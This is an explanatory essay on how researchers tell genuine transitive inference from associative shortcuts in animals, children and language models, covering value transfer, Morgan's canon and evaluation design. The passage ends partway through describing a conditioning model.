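# Telling genuine inference from associative shortcuts in language model reasoning

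## The task: choosing between items never seen together

Transitive inference means using two comparisons that share an item to infer a third comparison. If A ranks above B, and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Psychologists also use the term for a task in which the experimenter teaches or states the order of neighbouring items in a list (the premise pairs), then asks about two items whose order the subject was never given (a test pair). Children, monkeys, pigeons, fish and large language models have all taken versions of this task.

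Many of these subjects choose correctly, but it is much harder to tell how they arrived at the correct choice. One animal might pick A over C by combining the two things it learned about B, while another might pick A because picking A has always been rewarded, and both would get the same score. Bryson and Leong (2006), in *Primate errors in transitive 'inference'*, therefore use the term "transitive performance", which describes the behaviour and not the process behind it. The older name, "transitive inference", is still in use, and as the name of a task it does not presuppose how anyone solves it.

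### Why three items are too few

The smallest version needs three items. On some trials an animal sees A and B, and gets food for choosing A. On others it sees B and C, and gets food for choosing B. Then A and C appear together for the first time. Allen, in *Transitive inference in animals*, notes that pigeons and rats are highly likely to choose A, and that this has a very simple explanation. During training, choosing A always brought food and choosing C never did. An animal that only tracks which items have brought food will therefore choose A, without using B to link the two premises.

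Psychologists call an explanation of this kind associative because it appeals to the strength each item gained from past reward or co-occurrence, without assuming any representation of the whole order. Children can take a similar shortcut, using a cue that gives the right answer without the premises that justify it. Zentall (2023) points out in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* that if the list runs from tall to short, A is always tall and C never is, so a child who remembers this can compare A and C without using B.

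### The five-item design

The usual remedy is a longer list. Five items give four premise pairs: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. The items are arbitrary. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* describes a version with photographs, in which hands beat a classroom, the classroom beats some bushes, the bushes beat a highway and the highway beats a sunset. Experimenters normally change the pictures' positions in the order from one subject to the next, so that a preference for a particular picture isn't mistaken for knowledge of the order.

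If the four pairs appear equally often, the payoffs look like this:

| Item | Wins against | Loses to | How often it is the right choice in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | nothing | always |
| B | C | A | half the time |
| C | D | B | half the time |
| D | E | C | half the time |
| E | nothing | D | never |

The critical test is B against D. The animal has never seen them together, and each was the right choice on half of the trials in which it appeared, so the tally that solved the three-item problem does not favor either. A list needs at least five items to include such a pair. Five items form ten pairs, four of which are premise pairs. Vasconcelos (2008), in *Transitive inference in non-human animals*, dismisses five of the remaining six as uninformative because each includes an end item, A or E. That leaves B and D as the only interior pair, meaning a test pair without an end item.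 Six items would give three interior pairs and seven would give six, but training quickly gets harder as items are added. Bryson and Leong remark that even children who master five items often cannot master seven.

A preference for B does not seem to be decisive evidence of inference, because equal reward rules out only the crudest associative explanation. B could still, for instance, pick up some value from appearing beside A, which always wins (value transfer). Dusek and Eichenbaum, who ran the task with rats in 1997, called the preference "unambiguous evidence for transitive inference", but Allen disagrees.

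### From children to monkeys

The design came out of a debate over whether young children can solve such problems. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that they cannot until about the age of seven, when they acquire the necessary logic. Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, argued that experimenters had mistaken failures of memory for failures of logic. A child who has forgotten that B is longer than C cannot reason from that fact, even with the necessary logic.

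The children saw pairs of coloured rods of different lengths, with the same length of each rod showing, so they could tell the rods apart only by colour. They learned by trial and error which rod in each pair was longer, and were tested only after they had memorised these premises. *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research* (Wright, 2020) gives the criterion as 90% correct on the premises. Under these conditions, children as young as four got B against D right at least 78% of the time.

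Wright doubts that the five-item task measures the same thing as the three-item task. The five-item task has twice as many premises and six test pairs instead of one, and its heavy training may change how children go about answering. In an experiment with 121 seven-year-olds, Wright found that they did better on a three-item task without training than on a five-item task with it. Wright later concluded that the five-item task draws on association and the three-item task on analysis, which is nearly the opposite of the usual view. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a child can pass the three-item version by remembering only that the red rod was "the longer one", which Bryant and Trabasso's design was meant to prevent.

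Wright cites a stranger result from Stromer and colleagues, in which a five-year-old and two adults of similar mental age learned two unrelated five-item lists. When asked to choose between B from one list and D from the other, all three chose B every time. No premise connects the lists, so the participants could not have deduced this choice. They had evidently learned something about B itself, either its value or its place in its own list, and chose on that basis.

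McGonigle and Chalmers gave squirrel monkeys the task in 1977. *Ordering and Executive Functioning as a Window on the Evolution and Development* (McGonigle and Chalmers, 2006) describes pairs of coloured tins in which the heavy tin was rewarded for some monkeys and the light one for others. The monkeys could not see weight, so they could not tell the answer by looking at the tins. They trained on the four pairs in list order, then in random order until they succeeded on nearly all of them, before seeing the six test pairs. Either choice on a test pair earned a reward, so the monkeys could not learn the answer during the test. Eight monkeys started and seven were included in the analysis. Vasconcelos puts their rate of transitive choices at 90%.

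The difference in weight also gave the monkeys a relation they could have reasoned with. Reward alone is a poor substitute, because getting food for choosing A when B is present need not place A above B on any scale. Vasconcelos gives an example of a relation that doesn't imply an order. If John likes Jessica and Jessica likes David, nothing follows about John and David.

The monkeys also faced three tins at once, and here they did worse. A subject that knows the order should always take the highest of the three. The monkeys took the highest 78% of the time, the middle one 22% and the lowest 1%, by Bryson and Leong's account. Harris and McGonigle later explained the errors with a short stack of rules, which the monkey checks from the top:

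1. If A is present, select it.
2. If E is present, avoid it.
3. If D is present, avoid it.
4. If B is present, select it.

This stack gets every pair right. When B, C and D appear together, the third rule applies, and the monkey avoids D and picks B or C at random. Over all possible trios, the rule-stack model predicts 75%, 25% and 0%, which is close to what the monkeys did. None of the rules compares positions in a list. A monkey could therefore choose almost perfectly between pairs using a mechanism that few people would call inference, and researchers could not have discovered this mechanism by testing pairs alone.

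Later experiments found positive results in chimpanzees, rats, pigeons, jays, crows, chicks and fish. Vasconcelos lists 21 five-item experiments in which the animals practised all four premise pairs together, and finds strong evidence of transitive choice in 14 of them.

A later pigeon experiment shows how loosely the choice of B can depend on the premises. In *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018) trained ten pigeons to peck coloured keys, over as many as 3,360 trials each. At the end of training, the birds chose C over D only about 40% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance, yet they preferred B to D. The researchers then drilled C against D until accuracy rose to 79%, but accuracy on B against C fell to 47%. The birds still preferred B to D. Inferring that preference requires both B over C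 and C over D, and the group was not reliably right on both pairs at either test. However, every pigeon had the same colour for each item, so a simple preference for green over yellow could have contributed to the choice of B.

### Symbolic distance

Some researchers looked at which test pairs subjects find easy, as well as whether they pass. Symbolic distance is how many places apart two items are in the list, so it is two for B and D and four for B and F. People and animals tend to do better on pairs that are further apart, which is called the distance effect.

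The effect of distance on accuracy can help show how a subject chooses between items. If the subject links one premise to the next, accuracy should fall with distance, because more distant items need more links and each link is another chance for error. If the subject instead represents all the items in order on an internal scale, accuracy should rise with distance, because distant positions are easier to tell apart. Zentall reads the usual finding, that accuracy rises with distance, as favouring the scale.

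The distance effect needs careful measurement because distant pairs are also more likely to contain an end item. In a five-item list, the only pair four places apart is A and E, which can be solved from reward history alone. Vasconcelos recommends comparing interior pairs that share their higher item, such as B with D, B with E and B with F in a seven-item list. Even a clean distance effect would not rule out associative accounts. Allen cites a simple neural network that De Lillo and colleagues built in 2001. They reported that it learned the premise pairs by ordinary error correction and reproduced the effect.

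### The same task for a language model

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for correct or preferred ones. The weights no longer change in ordinary use. Facts the model has stored in them, such as that Everest is higher than Mont Blanc, are called in-weights knowledge. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the information in it is called in-context information, which can affect the answer without changing the weights.

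An experimenter can state the premises in the prompt ("Tam is taller than Rika, Rika is taller than Joss") and ask about Tam and Joss, or train the premises into the model's weights and ask later without restating them. The second method is closer to the procedure used with pigeons. The three-item flaw also affects the prompt version, even though there are no food rewards. Tam appears only as the taller person and Joss only as the shorter, so a model that tracks just that will answer correctly. With four premises of the same form linking five people, the second and fourth people each appear once as taller and once as shorter, so this cue can't distinguish them.

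A model may answer directly, in which case any combining of premises has to happen inside the network (latent reasoning). Or it may first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, with each step becoming part of the input for the next. This gives researchers a written record that they can't get from monkeys, but the record is weaker evidence of inference than it looks, because a model can write a tidy derivation for an answer it would have given anyway.

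Tests of language models differ from the animal work mainly in how much the tester knows about the subject's past exposure. Camarena and colleagues could count how often their pigeons had completed each pair, and they knew that B and D had never appeared together before the first test. The five-item design depends on that knowledge, which someone testing a commercial language model mostly lacks. The training text runs to trillions of words, and developers seldom publish it. It may contain the order of the items, the exact pair in the test, or the whole puzzle with its solution, since such problems have long been standard in psychology. Even the customary letter labels are a problem, because a model can use alphabetical order to answer whether B ranks above D. Invented names remove some of these cues, but a model could still use familiar patterns in the puzzles themselves, for example if the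 person named first is usually the tallest.

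## What counts as inference and what counts as association

A model that picks Tam because the person named first is usually the tallest has inferred nothing about Tam. It is harder to say what would count as inference. Psychologists faced the same question about animals and mostly treated it as a choice between association and reasoning. For the five-item task, it helps to split reasoning into two processes, because they work and fail differently.

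### Three ways to choose B over D

The simplest candidate is a comparison of item values. The subject keeps one number for each item, its strength, which rises when choosing the item brings food and falls when it doesn't. Given two items, the subject picks the stronger. Nothing in its memory relates one item to another. B and D were each the right choice half the time, so B needs extra strength to beat D, and value transfer could supply it. Suppose each item gains a tenth of the reward rate of the item it loses to. B loses to A, whose rate is 1, and ends up at 0.60. D loses to C, whose rate is 0.5, and ends up at 0.55. The tenth is illustrative, but any positive share puts B ahead, and conditioning models can produce a similar gap in other ways.

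A subject with an ordered representation has placed all five items on one internal scale. B is second and D is fourth, so B is higher. A subject that compares values also compares two numbers, but those numbers are associative strengths rather than positions in an order. If the experimenter rewards the choice of D over E a thousand more times, D's strength may overtake B's, but D's position in the order stays the same.

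A subject can also derive the answer step by step, without placing the items on a scale. The subject retrieves the premises that B beats C and that C beats D, then concludes that B beats D because the relation is transitive. Comparing B with E would take one more premise.

| Process | What the subject stores | Why it picks B over D | What could upset the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing item values | A separate strength for each item | B is stronger | Many extra rewards for choosing D |
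| Reading an ordered representation | The positions of all items on one scale | B is higher | Misplacing B or D on the scale |
| Stepwise derivation | The premises and a rule for linking them | B beats C, and C beats D | Forgetting either premise |

Stepwise derivation is clearly inference, but reading positions off a scale is a less clear case. Allen notes that someone who sees A next to C and notices that A is larger has not reasoned, and reading two positions off a finished scale seems much the same. Building the scale, however, can require inference. If the experimenter taught only neighbouring pairs, the subject must have combined them to put all five items in order, and that was inference even if it happened long before the test. If someone had simply shown the subject the whole list, choosing B over D would be recall. Psychologists tend not to separate building the scale from reading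 it. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, for instance, applies the term "deductive reasoning" to building and using a single linear representation of the order.

Comparing learned strengths doesn't seem to count as inference. The strengths come from training on the premise pairs, but they can favour B over D even when the premises imply nothing about how the two compare. This suggests, as a rough criterion, that an inferred choice should depend on what the premises imply, changing when the implication changes and disappearing when there is none. Choices based on an ordered representation can fail this criterion too, as they did if Stromer's three participants chose between items from unrelated lists by comparing each item's position in its own list.

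### From a correct choice to an inference

When Dusek and Eichenbaum called the choice of B "unambiguous" evidence, they relied on an argument that looks something like this:

1. The animal reliably makes the correct choice, B over D.
2. The reward history of B and D does not explain this.
3. No other process short of inference explains it.
4. So the animal inferred that B ranks above D.

The first premise is questionable because it relies on the experimenter's definition of "correct". Allen points out that nothing in the stimuli or the training indicates to the animal that the items form an order. After teaching that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the experimenter could teach that D beats A, making the order circular. That is possible with food rewards, but not with length, which Bryant and Trabasso's children were learning about. Even if a pigeon prefers B very reliably, that preference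 is only correct if the pigeon has somehow come to treat the items as a series.

The second premise holds only for a simple count of rewards. Allen describes an experiment in which Zentall and Sherburne trained pigeons on two unconnected pairs, A with B and C with D. Choosing A always brought food, choosing C brought food half the time, and choosing B or D never did. The pigeons then tended to choose B over D. No premise linked the pairs, so there was nothing to infer, and B's only advantage was that it had appeared beside the more reliable item. This shows that value transfer happens in pigeons, but not that it is strong enough to explain every preference for B in the full task.

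Dusek and Eichenbaum also damaged the hippocampus, which is important for memory of facts and events, in some of their rats. These rats could still learn to choose between pairs of smells, but they did worse than intact rats on some of the new pairs, including B against D. Dusek and Eichenbaum took this as a sign that the hippocampus helps to represent the order. Frank, O'Reilly and Curran disagree in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* (2008). They had given people midazolam, a sedative thought to disrupt the hippocampus, and found that it badly impaired recall but improved performance on an implicit version of the task, which people can do without noticing the order. They argue that simple reinforcement learning, which relies on a different brain system, can explain the choice of B in animals and in some human studies. People on a sedative are not ideal to compare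 with rats that have permanent damage, but the drug result makes it hard to treat dependence on the hippocampus as a sign of inference.

The third premise is that every alternative fails, which nobody can establish by checking only the alternatives they have thought of. Allen considers a seven-item list with C tested against E. The neighbours of C and the neighbours of E have the same reward rates, so value transfer from a neighbour can't favour either. A defender of association could reply that C gains value from B, which gained it from A. They could add another stage of transfer for each longer list, and Allen observes that people will disagree about when this becomes implausible. Pinyon jays and scrub jays have learned seven-item lists, though only after hundreds of exposures to the training pairs.

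The three candidates above are not a complete list, and other alternatives may not involve values at all. Harris and McGonigle, for example, proposed that squirrel monkeys follow a short stack of rules, which picks B over D without comparing strengths or positions and without linking premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a more modest standard from the philosopher Julian Reiss, under which support for a hypothesis grows with the number and plausibility of the alternatives that researchers have eliminated. By this standard, choosing B over D is some evidence for inference because it eliminates the simplest alternative, but that evidence is far from unambiguous.

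Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not show whether the animal used an ordered representation or worked out the answer step by step. An animal might also use more than one process. Allen interprets the rat experiment as direct evidence that the training engages two systems, and suggests that the answer to "reasoning or conditioned associations?" may be "both".

### Whether there is a line to draw

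All of this assumes that association and inference are different kinds of process. In 2006 Allen defended a distinction that applies only to transitive inference. For Allen, a cognitive explanation appeals to "a retrievable unified representation of an entire ordered series", which the animal can consult about any pair in it. An associative explanation appeals only to links of varying strength between stimuli and actions. Allen thinks the difference would be obvious to an engineer, who would build the two systems differently. The cognitive system needn't be very powerful, and might store only short lists or work only for social rank.

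Allen thinks the laboratory task may be misleading about how animals learn rank. A troop of 80 baboons contains 3,160 possible pairs, and the order changes whenever one animal overthrows another. Monkeys keep up with such changes, while pigeons can take months to learn four pairs. Allen also cites an experiment by Beaugrand and colleagues in which hens watched a stranger fight a hen that already dominated them. If the stranger won, the watching hens never attacked it, and submitted at once if it attacked them. If it lost, they were much more likely to attack it and win. The hens learned from a single fight, so slow learning is evidently not a general limit of bird brains. But as evidence of inference, the experiment has the same weakness as the three-item task, because a hen that avoids recent winners would behave the same way.

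Allen's definition also leaves out stepwise derivation. A subject that remembers four separate premises and links them when asked is plainly reasoning, even though it has no unified representation of the series. This omission matters little for pigeons, since few people think they work through premises one at a time. But a language model can have all the premises in its prompt and write out the links, so stepwise derivation needs its own category there.

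Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?*, doubt that anyone can separate rational from associative processes in general. In their example, an experiment by Akins and Zentall, Japanese quail watched another quail work a lever with its beak or its feet. Observers copied the method only if they had seen it earn food. They may have wanted food and believed that the same action would get it for them, but association could also explain the copying. Quail often eat in company, so the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding in itself. An observer already inclined to mimic would then get a small reward for watching a successful peck, which would strengthen its own tendency to peck.

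Papineau and Heyes then propose a test in which pecking produces red food, stepping produces green food, and the observer birds eat all the red food they want before their turn at the lever. A bird with only an urge to peck should peck just as much, whereas a bird that believes pecking brings red food should peck less. However, an association between pecking and red food would also predict less pecking, so the experiment could rule out the bare urge but not this second associative explanation.

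They conclude that neither of the usual ways to distinguish rational from associative processes works. If rational processes are those that use representations, then conditioned animals are rational too, since an animal that has learned to press a lever for food carries the information that pressing brings food. Requiring a rational process to be able to draw any inference from the available information would probably exclude every animal. They would rather ask which mechanism an animal has and what that mechanism lets it do.

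This weakens Allen's distinction less than it might seem to. A pigeon with strengths of 0.60 for B and 0.55 for D does have information, roughly that B is more rewarding than D, but Allen's distinction required only that it lack information about the order of the series. Allen accepts that a general definition may be unavailable and considers the general debate too abstract to be instructive. The two positions lead to much the same advice, which is to describe a specific mechanism and find out what it predicts.

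A more serious difficulty is that "association" can refer to how a system learns or to what it has learned. Error correction is a way of learning, and an ordered representation is something a system might have learned. Nothing in either definition prevents error correction from producing an ordered representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mike Dacey calls association a "highly abstract filler term" that many different mechanisms could implement. If that is right, showing that an animal or a network learned by association does not settle how it chooses between B and D.

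### Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

A preference for B often fits more than one process, so researchers' conclusions depend on which explanation they accept by default. Many psychologists have followed a rule from C. Lloyd Morgan, who wrote on animal minds around 1900. According to *Morgan's Canon* (Steward, 2018), the rule is that nobody should explain an animal's activity by higher psychological processes if processes lower "in the scale of psychological evolution and development" can fairly explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that Morgan wanted psychologists to deny the higher faculty in such cases, not merely withhold judgment. In the five-item task, a psychologist following this rule would conclude that the pigeon does not infer if item values can explain its choice of B, which is a strong conclusion to draw from an experiment that fits both explanations.

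Buckner, in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, describes a similar rule as the standard method of comparative psychology, in which researchers can accept a cognitive explanation only after ruling out the associative ones. There is a decent argument for at least taking association seriously, since Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, cites evidence of associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, in insects and molluscs, and in people, whose efficiency at it helps predict their IQ.

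Heyes also shows how easily researchers can overlook an associative explanation. In one experiment, six chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colours. One colour brought banana to the chooser and to a partner next door, and the other brought banana only to the chooser. The chimpanzees favoured the token that fed both, and the researchers saw this as evidence that they were sensitive to the needs of others. But the banana came in noisy paper. If the rustle had become rewarding through its link with banana, the chimpanzees could have favoured that token because it produced two rustles instead of one. The preference vanished when there was no partner, but this fits both explanations, since there was then no second rustle and no partner to feed.

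Even so, Heyes wants researchers to consider association as a possible explanation, not assume it by default. One reason not to assume it is that arguing from how common association is may be circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irina Mikhalevich objects that if researchers credit association whenever the evidence is compatible with it, association will look more common than it is.

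Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* lists nine definitions of a simpler hypothesis in comparative psychology, some of which conflict. A process might count as simpler because more species have it, which favours association, or because it needs less experience to produce the behaviour, which often doesn't favour it. Voudouris accepts using simplicity to think up hypotheses but not to choose between them. Calling association the "null hypothesis" causes a separate confusion. In statistics, the null hypothesis is usually that the factor under study has no effect, and there are good reasons to reject it before claiming an effect. Those reasons don't apply to association, which is a substantive theory about what caused the behaviour.

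The odds of inference against association after an experiment equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the animal infers divided by its probability if the animal compares values. If both hypotheses predict B equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so any conclusion that the animal was associating, or that it was inferring, rests on the starting odds alone. Morgan's canon in effect sets those starting odds in favour of association. Voudouris describes such a case, in which Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built two computer models of food-hiding birds, one that replays memories of past events and one that only adjusts preferences. Both models explained the results of 28 experiments.

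A better response is to find results that only one of the hypotheses predicts. Taylor and colleagues, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, recommend looking at an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes. That is how researchers discovered the squirrel monkeys' stack of rules. Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* likewise treats cognition as showing itself in a cluster of typical properties. On that view, no single choice, including B over D, could be decisive.

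It is unclear how many working scientists still use the canon to favour association. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses a 2025 survey of over 200 comparative psychologists, who did not appear to think the canon was about association and cognition at all. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, argues that the distinction itself is an artefact of researchers borrowing some hypotheses from human psychology and others from learning theory, then labelling them by source.

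### Carrying the standards over to AI

The same dispute has started again over language models. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, one side credits the models with human-like capacities, and the other attributes their performance to shallow pattern matching. There are strong grounds for suspecting pattern matching. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, explains that a model can do well on a test without the ability it is meant to measure. The model may have seen the test in training, worked out an answer from similar questions, or used an accidental cue. Mitchell recommends the methods of animal and infant research and cites Rane and colleagues, who applied them to transitive inference.

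Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles in which they had to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. These figures suggest that a right answer was weaker evidence of the intended reasoning in these models than in people, but they don't measure shortcuts directly, because the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

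*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a general version of this argument. Very different systems can produce the same outputs, so good output alone doesn't establish a cognitive ability. Part of the proposed method is to build non-cognitive systems that match a model's performance. A match would show that the performance can be achieved without inference, as De Lillo's small network did for the five-item task, but it would not show that the language model works in the same way as the non-cognitive system.

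It is also possible to be too suspicious, because a test can be failed for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe early experiments that seemed to show that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. The experimenters had moved a reward inside a container, and the dogs were following the container. Later tests suggested that dogs do have the ability. Similarly, language models have made mistakes in adding large numbers because they read text in chunks that can split a number in awkward places. Splitting numbers from right to left can greatly improve a model's arithmetic.

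Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. They distinguish performance, how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, from competence, its capacity to meet that standard in ideal conditions. As with Bryant and Trabasso's children, a tester should first check that a model has retained the premise pairs. Limits on computation can also hide an ability. A model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps.

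It is hard to know when to accept such an excuse. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models letter puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, and the models did substantially worse than on ordinary versions, while people did about equally well on both. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting through the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a program that counts for them. This reply is useful because it can be tested. If it is right, the models should recover when given such a tool. Without such a test, one could excuse any failure and so defend any claim of competence, just as one could reject any claim of inference by always proposing another associative explanation.

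Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's method because people don't use it. A general procedure for adding counts as competence at addition even if it is unlike ours, whereas a table of memorised sums does not. Similarly, a model that arranges items in a way no person would should still count as making transitive inferences if its method works for new items and new premises.

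Next-word prediction is a language model's task, and in transitive inference a model could do that task by comparing item strengths, by consulting an ordering of the items or by working through the premises. Some critics say that a language model only predicts the next word, which leaves open which of these methods it uses. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that such claims need further justification, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines debunking arguments of this kind more broadly.

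### The associations open to a language model

Association has to mean something else for a language model, which is not given food for choosing B, and the word could mean at least four different things.

The most obvious associative shortcut is word co-occurrence. "Everest" often appears near "highest", so a model asked whether Everest is higher than Mont Blanc could answer from that link without comparing the two heights. In a prompt, the sentences around a name might create a similar link between that name and "taller".

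Frequency is a separate cue. People presumably write more about large cities than small ones, so a model could often identify the larger of two cities by always choosing the name that is more common in its training data. Even when a prompt names two people equally often, one of their names may be far more common in that data.

Prior beliefs about the items can make the premises unnecessary. If a model is told that elephants are heavier than dogs and dogs are heavier than mice, it can compare elephants with mice while ignoring both statements. It may do this using an ordered representation of animal sizes stored in its parameters. That would be more than a loose association between words, but the answer still wouldn't depend on the premises in the prompt. Asking the model to suppose that mice are heavier than dogs and dogs are heavier than elephants would make the premises contradict its beliefs.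 If it then chose the elephant as heavier than the mouse, it might have failed to reason from the premises, or it might have rejected the supposition.

Finally, a model could answer by matching the question to a premise with similar wording. Suppose the premises are that Tam is taller than Rika, Rika is taller than Joss, Joss is taller than Moss, and Moss is taller than Lena. The model answers yes to "Is Rika taller than Moss?" because the question resembles "Rika is taller than Joss". It also answers yes to "Is Moss taller than Rika?" because that resembles "Moss is taller than Lena". Asking in both directions would expose this shortcut, but it wouldn't expose a model that relies on prior belief, because that model would give consistent answers.

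## How learned values can produce correct choices without inference

An associative account of the five-item task must explain why B ends up stronger than D. B may gain value from A through value transfer, or it may lose less value than D because animals wrongly choose B less often. Both ideas have equations simple enough to work through by hand.

### Value transfer

Von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues (1991) proposed value transfer in *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons* after training pigeons on five white shapes. They dropped two of the six birds for learning too slowly. The other four chose B over D in 87.5% of tests, although no test choice brought food.

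In their theory, part of an item's value is direct and comes from the food that follows choosing it. The rest is a fixed share of the value of the item that beats it:

value of an item = direct value + *a* × value of the item that beats it

The share, *a*, lies between 0 and 0.5. The earlier example used a share of a tenth and applied it only to the winner's reward rate. The full theory applies the share to the winner's total value, including whatever the winner gained from the item above it.

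As an illustration, let the direct value be 1 for A, 0.5 for B, C and D, and 0 for E, and let the share be a fifth:

- A has nothing above it, so its value is 1.
- B is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70.
- C is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64.
- D is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.628.
- E is worth 0 + 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.126.

B's value is 0.072 higher than D's, and the values also give the correct choice in all four premise pairs. Any share below a half gives the same order, while at exactly a half B would be worth as much as A. Von Fersen and colleagues also tried versions in which value passes from the loser to the winner, or in both directions, and these put B above D too.

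A's learned value is 0.30 higher than B's, B's is 0.06 higher than C's, and C's is 0.012 higher than D's, so each gap is a fifth of the one before. D's value is 0.50 higher than E's, because choosing E never brings food. Pigeons should therefore find the end pairs easy and the middle pairs hard, and the four birds did.

With seven items, A to G, the same arithmetic gives these leads for the interior pairs:

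| Test pair | Places apart | Lead of the higher item |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | 2 | 0.072 |
| B and E | 3 | 0.074 |
| B and F | 4 | 0.075 |
| C and E | 2 | 0.014 |
| C and F | 3 | 0.015 |
| D and F | 2 | 0.003 |

C leads E by only 0.014, so the explanation weakens quickly towards the middle of the list. Changing the share doesn't help much, since no share between 0 and 0.5 puts D even 0.01 ahead of F.

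Von Fersen and colleagues extended their birds' list to seven items by adding a new shape at each end. They tested four birds on six interior pairs, and 17 of the 24 results were significantly above chance. That seems like a lot when the differences in value were so small, since the theory takes accuracy to be proportional to those differences.

The theory correctly predicted a surprising result, that lengthening the list would make the old bottom pair much harder. That pair had been the easiest because its losing shape never brought food. In the longer list, that shape beats the new bottom shape, so choosing it brings food half the time. In the worked example, the lead within the old bottom pair falls from 0.50 to 0.0005. The pigeons' best pair became their worst, even after hundreds more trials on it.

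The table also implies that accuracy should depend mostly on which item is higher and hardly at all on distance. An ordered representation with evenly spaced positions implies the reverse, so accuracy should be about the same for B and D, C and E, and D and F, which are all two places apart. In the pigeons' average scores, which item was higher explained 94% of the variation and distance explained 75%. But each figure comes from a line through only three points, and neither trend was statistically significant. An ordered scale with wider spacing at the top could also make accuracy depend on which item is higher.

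### Transfer without a list

If value passes between neighbours, it should also pass when the items form no list. Zentall and Sherburne (1994), in *Transfer of Value from S+ to S− in a Simultaneous Discrimination*, tested this with the two unconnected pairs that Allen describes. A brought food every time and C half the time, so if a fifth of their value passed to their partners, B would gain 0.20 and D 0.10. The pigeons chose B over D in almost 80% of tests, according to Zentall (2004), in *Pavlovian Processes in Simultaneous Discriminations*. Each of the four colours was used in every role, so a preference for one colour can't explain the result.

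Aitken (1999), in *Alternative accounts are preferable to value transfer theory*, argued that the birds' own reward histories could account for preferences in later experiments that Zentall's group had credited to transfer. The same kind of explanation could apply to the 1994 design. A bird might quickly learn to pick A, and so rarely pick B and get nothing. C is rewarded less reliably, so the bird might keep trying D for longer, and D would lose more value than B from unrewarded choices.

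This account has more trouble explaining an experiment by Zentall, Sherburne and colleagues in *Value transfer in a simultaneous discrimination* (1996). Once their pigeons preferred B to D, the researchers showed some of them A by itself and stopped rewarding pecks at it. These birds no longer preferred B, while birds given the same treatment with C still did. The birds' experience with B had not changed, so B's own reward history can't explain the lost preference. A more likely explanation is second-order conditioning, in which B becomes attractive because it is paired with A, and A is paired with food.

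An experiment by Steirn and colleagues, which Vasconcelos describes, was structured more like a list. The pigeons learned that A beats B, and separately that A beats E, E beats C and C beats D. These pairs don't determine whether B ranks above D, yet the birds preferred B. Value transfer predicts this preference because B appeared beside A, while D appeared beside C, which was rewarded less reliably. The result doesn't rule out an ordered representation, though, since a bird that ranked items by their number of steps below A would also choose B.

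It is less clear how much transfer contributes to the ordinary five-item task. In *Transitive Inference in Pigeons*, Weaver, Steirn and Zentall (1997) rewarded choices of A only half the time, so that A had no more value to pass to B than C had to pass to D. Their pigeons still preferred B to D. Zentall, Weaver and Sherburne (1996), in *Value transfer in concurrent-schedule discriminations by pigeons*, discuss a result of Belke's that suggested the opposite effect, contrast, in which a frequently rewarded neighbour makes an item less attractive. Zentall's 2004 review adds that contrast develops when pigeons have long experience of the outcome of pecking the losing item. That could matter in the five-item task, where pigeons peck B often because choosing it over C is rewarded.

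### How mistakes put the values in order

Suppose an animal keeps one number for each item and tends to pick the item with the higher number. If it usually gets all four premise pairs right (A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E), its numbers must decrease from A to E. B's number is then higher than D's, so the animal will tend to pick B over D, even if it has never had to compare them and doesn't know that the items form a series.

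People may do something similar. Zentall's 2023 review describes an experiment in which people learned the pairs by trial and error, without being told what the task was about. They reliably chose B over D, but their performance was unrelated to whether they had noticed the order.

This leaves the problem of how training produces the right numbers. Couvillon and Bitterman proposed in 1992 that ordinary conditioning is enough. As Wynne (1995), in *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance*, explains, their model changes the value *V* of an item only when the animal chooses that item:

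- After food, the new value is *V* + *u*(1 − *V*).
- After no food, the new value is *V* − *dV*.

Here *u* sets how much a reward counts and *d* sets how much a missing reward counts. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing X over Y is X's value divided by the sum of the two values. Couvillon and Bitterman adjusted this probability with another formula.

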